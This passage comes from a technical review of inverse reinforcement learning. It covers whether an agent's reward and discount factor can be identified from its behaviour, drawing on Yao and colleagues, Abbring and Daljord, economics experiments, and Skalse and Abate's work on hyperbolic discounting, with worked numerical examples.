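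For any assumed set of discount factors, these equations are linear in the reward and the value functions. With K agents, n states and k actions, there are K × k × n equations in (K + 1) × n unknowns. Yao and colleagues' Proposition 2 compares the rank of the coefficient matrix with its rank after the observed log-probabilities are added as an extra column. If the extra column raises the rank, no reward fits all the agents under the assumed discount factors. If the rank stays the same and equals (K + 1)n − 1, exactly one reward fits, up to a constant.

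A failed test may therefore mean that the assumed discount factors are wrong. But wrong discount factors can also pass the test, as they did with the two householders, and then the only reward that fits is wrong too.

### What the search found

Yao and colleagues applied the test in three small simulated domains:

- In the toy domain, an agent in a starting state has three actions. One leads to a final state worth 10 with probability 0.95. Another leads with probability 0.9 to a state worth 6, and the third with probability 0.6 to a state worth 7. Both of these states then lead to the final state. If an action fails, the agent stays where it is and tries again.
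- In the big-small domain, an agent on a grid chooses between a reward of 2 in one corner and a reward of 20 in another, and each step costs 2.
- In the cliff domain, an agent on a grid can reach a reward of 20 but risks a fall that costs 10.

They ran the test on the policies of three agents in each domain and tried every combination of discount factors in steps of 0.01, about a million in all. In all three domains, only the true discount factors allowed a reward that fit the policies. They conclude that the reward and the discount factors are easier to identify when the agents are more varied.

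With only two agents in the toy domain, however, every pair of different discount factors passed the test, each with a single reward. To measure the harm a wrong pair does, Yao and colleagues generated 100 random variations of the domain, each with new transition probabilities and a new discount factor. For each variation, they found the best plan under each inferred reward and calculated the share of the best achievable value it lost, measured by the true reward. For about 40 per cent of the inferred rewards, the average loss was more than half of that value.

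Counting the unknowns explains the result for two agents and casts doubt on the result for three. In the toy domain, an agent's actions matter only in the starting state, where its choice among three actions gives two independent probabilities. Two agents give four probabilities, which are just enough to determine the rewards of the four states for any assumed pair of discount factors, but not to test whether that pair is correct. A third agent adds two probabilities and another unknown discount factor. There are then six probabilities and seven unknowns (four rewards and three discount factors), so we should expect a curve of solutions.

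The curve does exist. In one example, λ = 1, the agent collects the final reward once, and the true discount factors are Yao and colleagues' values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.95. The true rewards, from the starting state to the final one, are 0, 6, 7 and 10. Rewards of 13.0, 5.78, 0.04 and 9 produce exactly the same three policies if the discount factors are 0.168, 0.390 and 0.890. Along the curve, the discount factors range from about 0, 0.25 and 0.81 to 0.41, 0.59 and 1. A search in steps of 0.01 was bound to find the true discount factors, which are multiples of 0.01, but it could easily miss the other solutions because the curve can pass between the points it checks.

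By the same count, a fourth agent would supply as many numbers as there are unknowns. The two grids are more promising even with three agents, because agents have a real choice in most squares. If the rank condition holds, each agent's record determines both V and r + γV up to constants. Equating the reward across two agents then gives one equation per state in three unknowns (γ₁, γ₂ and a constant), and a grid has many more than three states.

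### Two ways to learn both

Checking a million combinations is slow, and with real data no combination would fit exactly. Yao and colleagues therefore developed two algorithms that search for the reward and the discount factors together. In both, an inner step finds the best reward for a given set of discount factors, and an outer step chooses the next set to try using Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far to identify promising sets. In the toy domain, the search took at most 100 trials.

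One algorithm, for agents that always choose the best action, extends Ng and Russell's method of maximising the margin between the chosen actions and the alternatives. For fixed discount factors this is a linear programme, which computers can solve quickly. The obvious way to learn the discount factors too is to add up these margins over all the agents and choose the discount factors that make the total largest. In the toy domain, this assigned discount factors of 0, 1 and 1 to the three agents and gave a reward only to the final state.

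With a discount factor of 0, the agent that heads straight for the final state has a margin of 9.5, because its other actions give no immediate reward. With a discount factor of 1, delay doesn't reduce the value of a reward, so all three routes are worth 10 and the other two agents are indifferent between them. Their margins are therefore zero, but the first agent's large margin makes up for this in the total. The solution allows all three policies, but it can't explain why the second and third agents behave differently.

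Yao and colleagues instead maximise the smallest margin, so one agent's clear preference can't compensate for another's indifference. Some actions may be tied under every suitable reward, which would make the smallest margin zero whichever reward was chosen. The algorithm therefore first solves a linear programme to find the states and actions where a strict preference is possible, and counts only those. It also limits the size of the rewards and penalises large ones.

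The other algorithm is for soft-optimal agents and builds on maximum causal entropy IRL. That method searches for the most random policy that matches the agent's discounted visits to each state. When γ is known, a property called strong duality makes this equivalent to finding the reward that makes the observed actions most likely, which is easier to compute. Yao and colleagues prove that this equivalence no longer holds when the discount factors are unknown, and that the rewards and discount factors with the highest likelihood may not reproduce the agents' policies.

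This likelihood is a discounted sum of the log-probabilities of the agent's actions, with the term for step t multiplied by γ^t. Because the log-probabilities are negative, a lower γ can raise the sum just by giving less weight to later steps, even if the model then predicts the actions less well. The algorithm avoids this by using the likelihood only in the inner step, where the discount factors are fixed. It then checks whether the resulting policies match the agents' visits. If they do, it scores the discount factors by the total entropy of the policies. Otherwise, it penalises them by the size of the mismatch.

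### The right order at the wrong level

The next table compares the true discount factors with the learned ones. For optimal agents, it gives the range of discount factors that lead to the same behaviour. (Yao and colleagues give the lowest true value for the soft-optimal agents in the big-small domain as 0 in one place and 0.1 in another.)

| Domain | True ranges, optimal agents | Learned by the linear programme | True values, soft-optimal agents | Learned by the entropy method |
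|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | 0–0.43, 0.43–0.87, 0.87–1 | 0, 0.35, 1 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.95 | 0.53, 0.82, 0.98 |
| Big-small | 0–0.2, 0.2–0.68, 0.87–1 | 0.38, 0.74, 1 | 0 or 0.1, 0.45, 0.9 | 0.30, 0.62, 0.98 |
| Cliff | 0.06–0.28, 0.28–0.52, 0.52–0.95 | 0.04, 0.44, 0.84 | 0, 0.2, 0.52 | 0, 0.31, 0.55 |

Both algorithms rank the agents correctly by patience in every domain, but their estimates of the discount factors are much less reliable. Only about half of the linear programme's estimates fall in the right range, and most of the entropy method's are too high.

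The linear programme's reward for the toy domain shows how a discount factor that is too low can still fit the behaviour. The algorithm learned rewards of 0, 8.83, 10 and 10 instead of 0, 6, 7 and 10. It overvalued the state worth 6, so a less patient agent would choose that state. An agent switches to it when its discount factor passes 0.43 under the true reward, but 0.16 under the learned reward. A discount factor of 0.35 can therefore explain the middle agent's behaviour under the learned reward, even though it is too low under the true one.

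The entropy method may overestimate discount factors because it scores solutions by total entropy, which rises with γ as later steps get more weight. In practice, the algorithm accepts any policy that matches the agent's visits within some tolerance, and Yao and colleagues say this lets in more solutions than their theory allows. Among the accepted solutions, the scoring rule favours those with higher discount factors.

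Yao and colleagues' algorithms recovered the correct order of the discount factors in three domains, but they don't prove that the algorithms always will. In the toy domain, along the curve of solutions for the soft-optimal agents, the gap between any two discount factors is the true gap multiplied by 10 and divided by the reward of the final state. The order therefore can't change as long as that reward is positive, however far the discount factors themselves move. This guarantee doesn't extend to the householders, because their reward could depend on the action and u could be positive or negative.

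### How well the rewards transferred

Yao and colleagues tested the learned rewards in random variations of each domain, using the same measure of loss as before. The table gives the average and standard deviation of the share of achievable value lost by planning with the learned reward.

| Algorithm | Toy | Big-small | Cliff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programme | 0.009 ± 0.040 | 0.039 ± 0.117 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
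| Entropy method | 0.21 ± 0.25 | 0.040 ± 0.065 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

Except for the entropy method in the toy domain, the average loss is at most 4 per cent, even though many of the learned discount factors are wrong. This is possible because the test never uses them. Each variation comes with its own discount factor, which the planner uses with both the true and the learned reward. A learned reward therefore does well if it leads to good plans over a wide range of discount factors.

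In the original toy domain, for example, the linear programme's reward leads to the wrong action only for agents with a discount factor between 0.16 and 0.43. At 0.3, the wrong action loses 13 per cent of the achievable value. On the grids, the variations change how reliably the agent moves in its intended direction, but the rewards stay in the same squares. A learned reward that puts roughly the right values in the right squares will usually lead to a good plan. The test is weaker evidence of what would happen if the cliff moved, or of how much the agents value one outcome over another. Even in this test, the standard deviation of the linear programme's loss in the big-small domain is three times the average, so some variations must have gone much worse than others.

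The entropy method's loss in the toy domain is 0.21, about the same as the 0.213 that Yao and colleagues report for the obvious extension of the linear programme, which ignored both intermediate states. They attribute the entropy method's loss to the reward of the starting state, which the method put at 3.4 instead of 0. They also write that both algorithms learned a larger reward for the state worth 7 than for the state worth 6, but the entropy method's rewards in the published version are 3.1 for the state worth 7 and 4.2 for the state worth 6. Better optimisation alone might not fix these errors, because one solution on the curve of exact solutions, with discount factors of 0.168, 0.390 and 0.890, also overvalues the starting state and reverses the order of the other two.

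Rawat and Rust cite a 2022 proof that rewards can transfer without being fully identified if the analyst observes behaviour in environments with linearly independent transition matrices. Yao and colleagues study agents that all act in the same environment, so the proof doesn't apply to their work, and their evidence for transfer is experimental.

They suggest extending the method to agents whose rewards and horizons both differ, which would fit people better but leave more unknowns to estimate. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026), which cites their work, studies human decisions and lets foresight vary with the state. Economists have mostly looked instead for assumptions about the reward that would let them identify the discount factor from one agent's choices.

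## Can one agent's behaviour reveal its own discount factor?

Each summer, a woman decides whether to take a trip with a travel company or stay at home. Every trip she pays for earns her a stamp, and two stamps get her the next trip free, after which her card is empty again. A paid trip costs her the same and gives her the same pleasure whether she starts with no stamps or one. The only difference is in what follows, because with one stamp, a paid trip makes the next one free. If she ignores the future, she will book equally often in either case. If she books more often with one stamp, she must care about later summers, and the size of the difference shows how much.

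The argument assumes that the first stamp changes her prospects but not the current reward from a paid trip. This is an exclusion restriction, and many economists have used such restrictions informally. Abbring and Daljord mention a study by Rossi, who found that drivers in a petrol station's reward programme bought fuel more often as they accumulated points. They also describe a study by Finkelstein and colleagues of American drug insurance. Patients in their data paid 25 per cent of their drug costs until the year's total reached $2,510, and then the full cost up to $5,726. A patient who ignores the future changes her spending only when she passes the $2,510 threshold, while one who looks ahead cuts back as she approaches it.

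### An equation with one unknown

To turn the difference in choices into a value for γ, Abbring and Daljord also need an anchor action with a reward of zero. For the traveller this is staying at home. Write m(s) for −log π(anchor|s), which the analyst can calculate from the record. For any given γ, the earlier equation for an anchor then determines V in every state:

V(s) = m(s) + γ × [expected V after the anchor action]

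Now let F(s) be the expected V after some other action a minus the expected V after the anchor. The log-odds of choosing a over the anchor in state s are

r(s,a) + γF(s)

Take two states x and y in which a has the same reward, and subtract. The reward drops out:

[log-odds in x] − [log-odds in y] = γ × [F(x) − F(y)]

The analyst can measure the left side, and the right side depends only on the record and γ, so γ is the only unknown. Economists call an equation like this a moment condition.

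Suppose the traveller books in 20 per cent of summers when she has no stamps, 30 per cent when she has one and 42.3 per cent when she has two. (To estimate these rates, the analyst would have to follow many similar customers.) Staying at home leaves her card unchanged, so V(s) is simply m(s)/(1 − γ). The values of m are 0.2231, 0.3567 and 0.5499. A trip taken with one stamp therefore improves her prospects by 0.1932/(1 − γ), and a trip taken with none improves them by 0.1336/(1 − γ). Her log-odds of booking are 0.539 higher with one stamp than with none, so

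0.539 = 0.0596 × γ/(1 − γ)

This gives γ = 0.90. The analyst can then work out the rewards, which are −2.6 for a paid trip and 2.6 for a free one.

An exclusion restriction would not be enough without the anchor. Suppose the landlord of the householder with u = 6.9, c = 2 and γ = 0.9 writes to tell her that he will install a new, reliable boiler next year. This makes a service this year pointless, so her log-odds of booking one fall from 1.1 to −2. The fall of 3.1 equals 0.5γu, so γu = 6.2, but this does not determine γ and u separately. A correct anchor can separate them. If the analyst wrongly assumes that skipping a service is worth zero in both reliable and faulty years, the moment condition predicts that the letter will not change her log-odds, whatever γ is. Abbring and Daljord show that the anchor's reward may vary between states as long as the analyst knows by how much. An analyst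 who knew that a reliable year was worth 6.9 more than a faulty one could therefore recover γ = 0.9.

### Why there can be several answers

The traveller's equation has a single solution because γ/(1 − γ) always rises with γ. In other problems, the difference in prospects, F(x) − F(y), can shrink as γ rises, so a low γ and a high γ may predict the same difference in behaviour.

Abbring and Daljord give an example with three states and two actions, one of them the anchor. The other action has the same reward in states 1 and 2. The agent chooses it 50 per cent of the time in state 1, 49 per cent in state 2 and 10 per cent in state 3, so the log-odds of choosing it are 0.040 higher in state 1 than in state 2. This action leads from state 1 to states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and from state 2 to states 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.25 and 0.75. In states 1 and 2, the anchor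 keeps the agent in the same state with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to state 3. From state 3, the anchor always leads to state 2. The table shows the predictions under different discount factors.

| γ | Difference in prospects, F(1) − F(2) | Predicted difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.126 | 0.013 |
| 0.34 | 0.119 | 0.040 |
| 0.76 | 0.091 | 0.069 |
| 0.95 | 0.042 | 0.040 |
| 0.99 | 0.011 | 0.011 |

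Discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 both fit the behaviour exactly. The agent may have a low discount factor and face a large difference in future prospects, or have a high one and face a small difference. The difference is smaller for a patient agent because it gives more weight to later steps, which in this example partly offset the advantage at the next step. The two solutions also imply different rewards in states 1 and 2, where the action's reward exceeds the anchor's by about 0.08 if γ is 0.34 and by about 0.28 if γ is 0.95.

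Abbring and Daljord prove that, under mild conditions, only finitely many discount factors below any bound less than 1 can solve the equation. They also describe cases with a single solution. In one, a woman gains experience by working and may lose it by not working. Work has the same immediate reward for a novice as for a learner with some experience, but the learner is closer to a higher wage and has experience to lose. Raising γ always widens the predicted gap between their choices, so only the true value, 0.80, matches the observed gap.

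A second exclusion restriction can also rule out false solutions. In another of Abbring and Daljord's examples, one restriction allows discount factors of 0.17 and 0.90, and another allows 0.07 and 0.90, so only the true value, 0.90, satisfies both. But when they changed the choice probabilities by less than a percentage point to imitate sampling error, the solutions became 0.16 and 0.91 for one restriction and 0.25 and 0.68 for the other, and no value satisfied both. They therefore recommend reporting every discount factor that comes close enough to satisfying the equations. In this example, those values formed two separate ranges, from 0.10 to 0.28 and from 0.79 to 0.91.

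### Magnac and Thesmar's restriction

Magnac and Thesmar had already found a condition in 2002 that gives a single answer. They compare two plans. In one, the agent takes action a now and the anchor at the next step, then acts optimally. In the other, it takes the anchor both times, then acts optimally. They call the difference in value between these plans the current value, and assume it is the same in states x and y. This removes everything after the next step from the comparison, so m replaces V in the moment condition. The right side is then γ times a known number, and the equation has at most one solution. For the record with three states, the solution is γ = 0.040/0.129, or 0.31.

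It is hard to know when the assumption holds. Despite its name, the current value includes expected future rewards, and Abbring and Daljord find it hard to think of natural situations where a variable changes an agent's prospects but not the current value. The assumption is false for the traveller, and using it gives γ = 9, which is impossible.

Applied researchers have often confused the two restrictions. Abbring and Daljord quote a study by Bayer and colleagues of where people choose to live. Bayer and colleagues argued that a neighbourhood's past amenities help predict its future ones but don't affect residents' current utility, and they cited Magnac and Thesmar for the claim that this identifies the model. But this assumption restricts the current reward, so it may leave several possible discount factors.

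### How an exclusion restriction can fail

Observed behaviour can contradict a model with an exclusion restriction, unlike one that leaves the reward unrestricted. If the agent in the example with three states had taken the action 48 per cent of the time in state 2 instead of 49, the difference in log-odds would have been 0.080, and no discount factor would have fitted. Similarly, if the traveller had used her free trips in only 38 per cent of summers, the equation would have given γ = 1.02. Abbring and Daljord suggest solving the equation without forcing γ to be between 0 and 1, then testing whether the estimate is significantly outside that range.

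When an estimate falls outside the range, the analyst knows that some assumption is wrong but not which one. In the example of the householder with the landlord's letter, the exclusion restriction was true but the anchor was false.

A false restriction can also fit the data perfectly. Suppose another traveller ignores the future but enjoys watching her card fill up. Her reward for a paid trip is −1.39 with no stamps and −0.85 with one, and her reward for a free trip is −0.31. She books exactly as often as the first traveller, so the analyst again infers γ = 0.90, although her γ is 0. In the insurance study, patients who have already spent a lot may value the next prescription more because they are sicker. The analyst needs other evidence to rule out such explanations.

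Sampling error also affects the estimate of γ. If the analyst estimated that the first traveller used 40 per cent of her free trips, the estimate of γ would be 0.96, and at 44 per cent it would be 0.86. An estimate of that percentage from a thousand summers with a full card has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points.

### Exits and final periods

Several values of γ can satisfy the moment condition because the analyst needs γ to calculate V. An action that ends the problem removes this difficulty. Rawat and Rust describe Lee and colleagues' study of readers of serialised fiction, who can stop at any episode. Lee and colleagues set the reward for stopping at zero, and nothing follows stopping, so V(s) is −log π(stop|s). The moment condition is then linear in γ, and Magnac and Thesmar's restriction coincides with an exclusion restriction on the reward.

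Lee and colleagues used the exit to identify the reward, but the same set-up could reveal γ. Suppose that two episodes are equally enjoyable, but one ends on a cliffhanger. Readers stop after that episode 10 per cent of the time and after the other 30 per cent of the time. The value of the next state is minus the log of the probability of stopping, so the two values are 2.30 and 1.20. If the odds of reading the episode with the cliffhanger are 2.7 times the odds of reading the other, γ is log 2.7 divided by the difference between those values, 1.10, which gives 0.90.

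An anchor that resets the problem works the same way. In Rust's model of bus engines, a replacement returns the mileage to zero, so the prospects after it don't depend on the old mileage. An analyst using an exclusion restriction would still need two mileages with the same running cost, and Abbring and Daljord doubt that this is plausible for buses. They also point out that an exit doesn't help if nothing links one period to the next. A firm that can enter and leave a market for free maximises its profit in each period, so its decisions reveal nothing about γ.

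A known final period can provide the same information. Suppose the travel company announces that it will close after next summer. In its last summer stamps have no future use, so the traveller's choices reveal her rewards directly. She books 7 per cent of the time if she has to pay and 93 per cent if the trip is free. The final summer is therefore worth 2.70 to her with two stamps and 0.07 with one, a difference of 2.63. In the summer before, she has one stamp and books 44 per cent of the time, so her log-odds of booking are 2.37 higher than for a paid trip in the last summer. The increase comes entirely from the chance to start the final summer with two stamps instead of one. That chance is worth 2.63γ to her a summer earlier, so γ is 2.37/2.63, or 0.90.

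This calculation assumes that the rewards stay the same from one summer to the next, which Abbring and Daljord treat as an exclusion restriction on time. It doesn't assume that a paid trip has the same reward with no stamps as with one. They prove that comparing the last two periods gives at most one discount factor, while comparing the last period with the period T steps earlier may give up to T. Economists have applied this argument to mobile-phone contracts and to the pay of sales staff. The argument fails if people's tastes change near the end, as with the tenant who minds the plumber's visits only when she is packing.

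### Assuming a form for the reward

Many analysts instead assume that the reward has a simple mathematical form. Rust's assumption that running costs rise in a straight line with mileage works much like an exclusion restriction, because it means that another 5,000 miles adds the same amount to the monthly cost whether the engine is new or old. If the manager responds differently to those miles on a new engine than on an old one, the analyst attributes the difference to future consequences. With this assumption, Rust could compare a γ of 0.9999 with a γ of 0.

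Abbring and Daljord cite a proof by Komarova and colleagues that such assumptions can identify γ without an exclusion restriction. The result depends on knowing the distribution of the agent's private shocks. Norets and Tang showed that if the analyst doesn't know this distribution, a range of discount factors may fit the agent's behaviour even when the form of the reward is correct.

Analysts often combine an exclusion restriction with a convenient form for the reward and estimate γ and the rewards together. Abbring and Daljord warn that it is then unclear how much of the information about γ comes from the exclusion restriction, which has an economic justification, and how much from the form, which is usually more arbitrary. They suggest estimating γ from the moment condition first and the rewards afterwards, so that choosing the wrong form for the reward can't affect the estimate of γ.

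### Choices between dated payments

Experimenters can avoid some of these problems by asking people to choose between sums of money on different dates. This seems to make the rewards known, so that the choices reveal γ directly. If someone is indifferent between 3,000 kroner now and 3,750 kroner in a year, her discount rate appears to be 25 per cent.

That calculation assumes that an extra krone is always worth the same to her. If her satisfaction, or utility, instead grows with the square root of the amount, the later payment is worth only about 12 per cent more to her than the earlier one, so her discount rate is about 12 per cent. The analyst therefore needs to know the curvature of her utility, which is how quickly it flattens out as the payment grows.

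In *Eliciting Risk and Time Preferences*, Andersen, Harrison, Lau and colleagues (2008) measured both the curvature of utility and the discount rate in an experiment with 253 Danish adults. Participants chose between a payment in one month and a larger payment later, and, in separate tasks, between lotteries. The lottery choices reveal curvature because someone whose utility flattens out quickly will give up some expected money to avoid risk. When they assumed that utility was linear in money, Andersen and colleagues estimated an average discount rate of 25.2 per cent a year, which corresponds to an annual discount factor of about 0.80. When they estimated curvature and the discount rate together, the rate fell to 10.1 per cent, a factor of about 0.91. The lower rate depends on the assumption that the same utility function governs choices about risk and choices about time.

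In *The Joint Identification of Utility and Discount Functions From Stated Choice Data*, Dubé, Hitsch and Jindal (2014) asked people in a survey when, if at all, they would buy a Blu-ray player, and varied its current and future prices. Future prices don't change the immediate reward from buying today, so varying them provides an exclusion restriction. The survey also told people what prices to expect, whereas an analyst of ordinary sales data would have to guess their expectations. The study estimated an average discount rate of 43 per cent a year, or an annual γ of about 0.70, with large differences between people. The choices were hypothetical, and people may be more or less patient when they spend real money.

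### Attempts in machine learning

In *Estimation of Discount Factor in a Model-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework*, Giwa and Lee (2021) tried to infer both the reward and the discount factor, γ, from a single agent's behaviour. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of each state, and that the probability of a whole path is proportional to the exponential of its discounted reward. Their algorithm starts with random weights and a random γ, then adjusts both to make the observed paths more likely.

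They tested it on simulated agents. On a grid of 25 squares, the estimates of γ were generally within 0.02 of the true value when few squares had rewards, and within 0.03 otherwise. In one case with a true γ of 0.8, the estimate improved from 0.79 with 150 paths to 0.80 with 240. In another environment the true reward was not a weighted sum of the features. The estimates of γ were still within 0.02, but the learned reward was most accurate in areas where the true reward wasn't negative.

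It's hard to see how the behaviour could have supplied such precise estimates. Giwa and Lee generated the paths from agents that always chose the best action, and the best policy usually stays the same when γ changes slightly. Two agents with the same reward but discount factors of 0.79 and 0.80 would therefore usually behave identically.

Their formula for the probability of a path contains information about γ because it discounts rewards but not the agent's preference for randomness, which makes choices noisier as the path goes on. With γ = 0.8, the log-odds of choosing the larger of two final rewards that differ by 1 are 1 at the start of the path and about 0.11 ten steps later. An analyst could infer γ from the rate at which choices become noisier, but the simulated agents always chose the best action, so their choices had no such noise.

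Giwa and Lee acknowledge that different combinations of reward and γ can give the same likelihood, but they argue that the problem disappears if the reward is sparse, meaning that most of its weights are zero. Sparsity isn't always enough, though. In the house with two rooms, even if a soft-optimal robot's reward has a single nonzero weight, for being in room 1, its choices reveal only the product of that weight and γ.

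*What is your discount factor?* (Tasdighi Kalat, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi) takes the whole reward function as known and looks for every γ that would make an observed policy optimal. In a simple example, an agent chooses between a reward of 1 now and nothing afterwards, or nothing now and a reward of 1 at every later step. The later rewards are worth γ/(1 − γ), so the agent prefers them if its γ is above 0.5. Its choice therefore shows only whether its γ is above or below 0.5.

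For larger problems, Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues use Smallwood's 1966 result that the best policy changes in only one state at a time as γ rises. Their algorithm therefore looks for where the observed policy stops being optimal by comparing it only with policies that differ from it in one state. With 100 states and 10 actions, this means 900 comparisons instead of 10¹⁰⁰. Each comparison involves solving a polynomial equation for the values of γ at which the two policies are equally good.

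Observing the same agent in several environments narrows the range of possible values for γ. In the simple example, if the agent prefers the later rewards to an immediate 8 but not to an immediate 10, its γ must be between 0.89 and 0.91. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues simulated agents with a γ of 0.9 in problems with 10 to 100 states, and changed the rewards and transition probabilities 20 times. The widest remaining range was 0.87 to 0.91, and in two of the four problems both ends of the range rounded to 0.90.

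These ranges depend on the assumed reward. If the 1, the 8 and the 10 are sums of money and the agent values money by its square root, the same two choices imply a γ between 0.74 and 0.76. Ignoring this curvature makes the agent look too patient here because the larger sum comes first. In the Danish experiment the larger sum came last, so ignoring curvature made people look too impatient.

### How current estimators treat γ

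Most recent methods still require the analyst to supply γ. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (van der Laan et al.), for example, treats γ as a given part of the model in both its theory and its algorithm.

Rawat and Rust note that economists sometimes estimate γ along with the other parameters. The method Rust developed to study bus engine replacement allows this. It solves the agent's problem for each trial set of parameters and keeps the set that makes the observed choices most likely. The information about γ then has to come from the assumed form of the reward or from an exclusion restriction.

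Two newer machine learning methods, adversarial IRL and GLADIUS, have γ built into their formulas. Adversarial IRL trains a neural network to distinguish the expert's behaviour from an imitator's, and separates the reward from a shaping term that contains γ. GLADIUS estimates long-run values and subtracts γ times the expected value of the next state to recover the reward. Neural networks make the estimated reward more flexible, but a flexible reward can also compensate more easily for a wrong γ, which makes γ harder to learn from the same record of behaviour.

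## What changes if the agent does not discount at a constant rate?

An agent with a constant discount factor loses the same proportion of a reward for each extra step of delay, however far away the reward is. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, cite extensive behavioural research suggesting that hyperbolic discounting describes humans and other animals better. A hyperbolic discounter gives a reward t steps away a weight of

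d(t) = 1/(1 + kt)

where a larger k means less patience. With k = 1 the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The first step of delay halves the value of a reward, but the sixth takes off only a seventh.

Preferences can therefore reverse as time passes. Offered 10 now or 15 one step later, an agent with k = 1 takes the 10, because the 15 is worth only 7.5 to it. If both rewards are five steps further away, they are worth 1.67 and 2.14, so the agent prefers the 15. Five steps later, it will prefer the 10. No constant γ can produce both preferences with the same two rewards, because the first requires γ below 2/3 and the second requires γ above 2/3.

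Economists often use a simpler form with two parameters, called present-biased or quasi-hyperbolic discounting. The weights on rewards at successive steps are 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on, with β between 0 and 1. The present-bias factor β lowers the weight of every later reward, and δ works like an ordinary discount factor. If β = 1, the discount factor is constant. With β = 0.6 and δ = 0.95, the agent prefers 10 now to 15 one step later, because the 15 is worth only 8.55 now. If both payments are five steps further away, the agent prefers the 15, which is then worth 6.62, to the 10, which is worth 4.64.

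Only a constant discount factor rules out such reversals. A choice between a payment now and a different payment one step later depends on the ratio d(1)/d(0), and the same choice seen from n steps earlier depends on d(n+1)/d(n). These ratios must all be equal for the agent never to change its mind.

### Three ways to plan

When preferences can reverse, an agent's behaviour also depends on what it expects itself to do later. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a gym. A woman can buy a membership or go home. If she buys it, she can then exercise or go home, and if she exercises, she enjoys the benefits one step later. The rewards are −1 for buying, −16 for exercising, 30 for the benefits and 0 for going home. With k = 1, the plan to buy and exercise is worth

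−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

at the start, so it beats going home. But once she is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and she would rather go home.

Skalse and Abate define three kinds of agent:

- A resolute agent makes the best plan at the start and keeps to it.
- A naive agent makes a new plan at every step, each time wrongly expecting to keep to it.
- A sophisticated agent foresees what it will choose later and does the best it can now, given those choices.

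To write down their action values, let W(n,s) be the most an agent could get from state s onwards if it could commit itself to a plan and gave the reward i steps later a weight of d(n+i). Then the values are

resolute, at time t: Q(s,t,a) = d(t) r(s,a) + expected W(t+1,s')

naive: Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + expected W(1,s')

sophisticated: Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + expected weighted total of the rewards its own later choices will bring

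(The published formula for the resolute agent omits d(t). Without it, exercising would be worth −16 + 10 = −6 at the gym and the resolute agent would go home, which contradicts the definition.)

| Agent | Value of buying, at the start | Value of exercising, at the gym | Behaviour without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | 1 | 2 | buys and exercises |
| Naive | 1 | −1 | buys and goes home |
| Sophisticated | −1 | −1 | never buys |

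Going home is worth 0 throughout. With a constant discount factor, the three agents would all behave in the same way.

A sophisticated agent also needs a rule for ties. Suppose it knows that at the next step it will be indifferent between a reward of 1 immediately and a reward of 2 one step later. For now, it prefers the later reward, which is worth 2/3 to it, while the earlier one is worth 1/2. Skalse and Abate assume that the agent will choose between tied actions with equal probability.

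Each agent is Boltzmann-rational, which makes its choices noisy, but it doesn't expect its later choices to be noisy. The analysis covers only tasks that end within a fixed number of steps, because hyperbolic discount weights add up to infinity, so an endless task could have infinite value.

An analyst who wrongly assumes a constant discount factor can misread the naive agent. Suppose the analyst sets the reward for going home to zero and sees the woman buy memberships and then leave. The analyst assumes she planned to leave, in which case the membership brings her nothing later, and so infers a reward of +1 for buying it, whatever γ is. The true reward is −1, and she bought the membership because she planned to use the gym.

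### What the behaviour leaves open

When the analyst knows both the discount function and the kind of agent, Theorems 6 and 7 of Skalse and Abate describe which rewards remain possible for the sophisticated and the naive agent. Two rewards produce the same behaviour if and only if, in each state, switching from one to the other changes the value of every action by the same amount. Theorem 5 shows that this amount can be any function of the state. To build the new reward, the analyst works backwards from the states where the task must end at the next step, adjusting the reward of each action to give it the required value.

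As with a constant discount factor, one number per state remains free, but there is no longer a simple formula like potential shaping. With a constant γ, the agent values a plan that starts one step from now at γ times what the plan will be worth when that step comes. These two values aren't proportional under hyperbolic weights, and the agent may even prefer a different plan when the step comes.

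The resolute agent is harder to analyse because its choice in a state can depend on when it gets there. In an example from Skalse and Abate's appendix, the agent chooses between a reward of 2 immediately and a reward of 3 one step later. If it starts at this choice, it compares 2 with 3/2 and takes the 2. If it arrives after two steps, it still uses the weights from the start, so it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits for the 3. Since the reward can't change with time, the same reward must be consistent with both choices, which rules out some rewards that would fit only one of them. Skalse and Abate leave open exactly which rewards remain.

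### Same behaviour, different optimal policies

Their main result, Theorem 8, concerns an analyst who infers a reward from an agent's behaviour and then plans with a different discount function. They prove that if the two functions differ at any delay that can occur, there is an environment in which every reward has a counterpart that gives the same behaviour under the agent's function but different behaviour under the analyst's. If the agent does not discount exponentially, meaning at a constant rate, the counterpart can also have a different optimal policy under exponential discounting.

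The proof uses an environment where the agent's only choice is to leave at once or start along a fixed path. Given any reward, adding x to the reward for leaving and x/d(t) to the reward at step t of the path changes the value of both options by exactly x under the agent's own weights, so its behaviour doesn't change. With k = 1 and t = 5, the addition to the path is 6x. A planner with γ = 0.9 values this at 0.59 × 6x, or about 3.5x, compared with x for leaving, so it prefers the path if x is large and positive enough, and prefers leaving if x is large and negative enough.

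The agent in this environment makes no later choices, so it can't abandon a plan, and the resolute, naive and sophisticated agents behave identically. The ambiguity therefore comes entirely from the mismatch between the agent's discount weights and the analyst's, as it did when the analyst assumed the wrong constant γ. But with hyperbolic discounting, no choice of γ removes the mismatch. With k = 1, a γ of 0.5 gives the right weight one step ahead, but two steps ahead it gives 0.25 instead of 0.33.

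One could object that the path is an unusual environment. Theorem 9 answers this by covering every task with a fixed limit on its length in which an action ever affects the next state, but it requires the two discount functions to differ one step ahead. The proof picks a state that the agent's choices can affect and that doesn't come after any other such state. As in the earlier detour example, it adds x to the reward for entering this state and subtracts x/d(1) from the reward for whatever the agent does there. At the gym, this state is being a member. With k = 1 and x = 12, the rewards change as follows:

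| | True reward | Alternative reward |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a membership | −1 | 11 |
| Exercising | −16 | −40 |
| Going home from the gym | 0 | −24 |
| Benefits of exercise | 30 | 30 |
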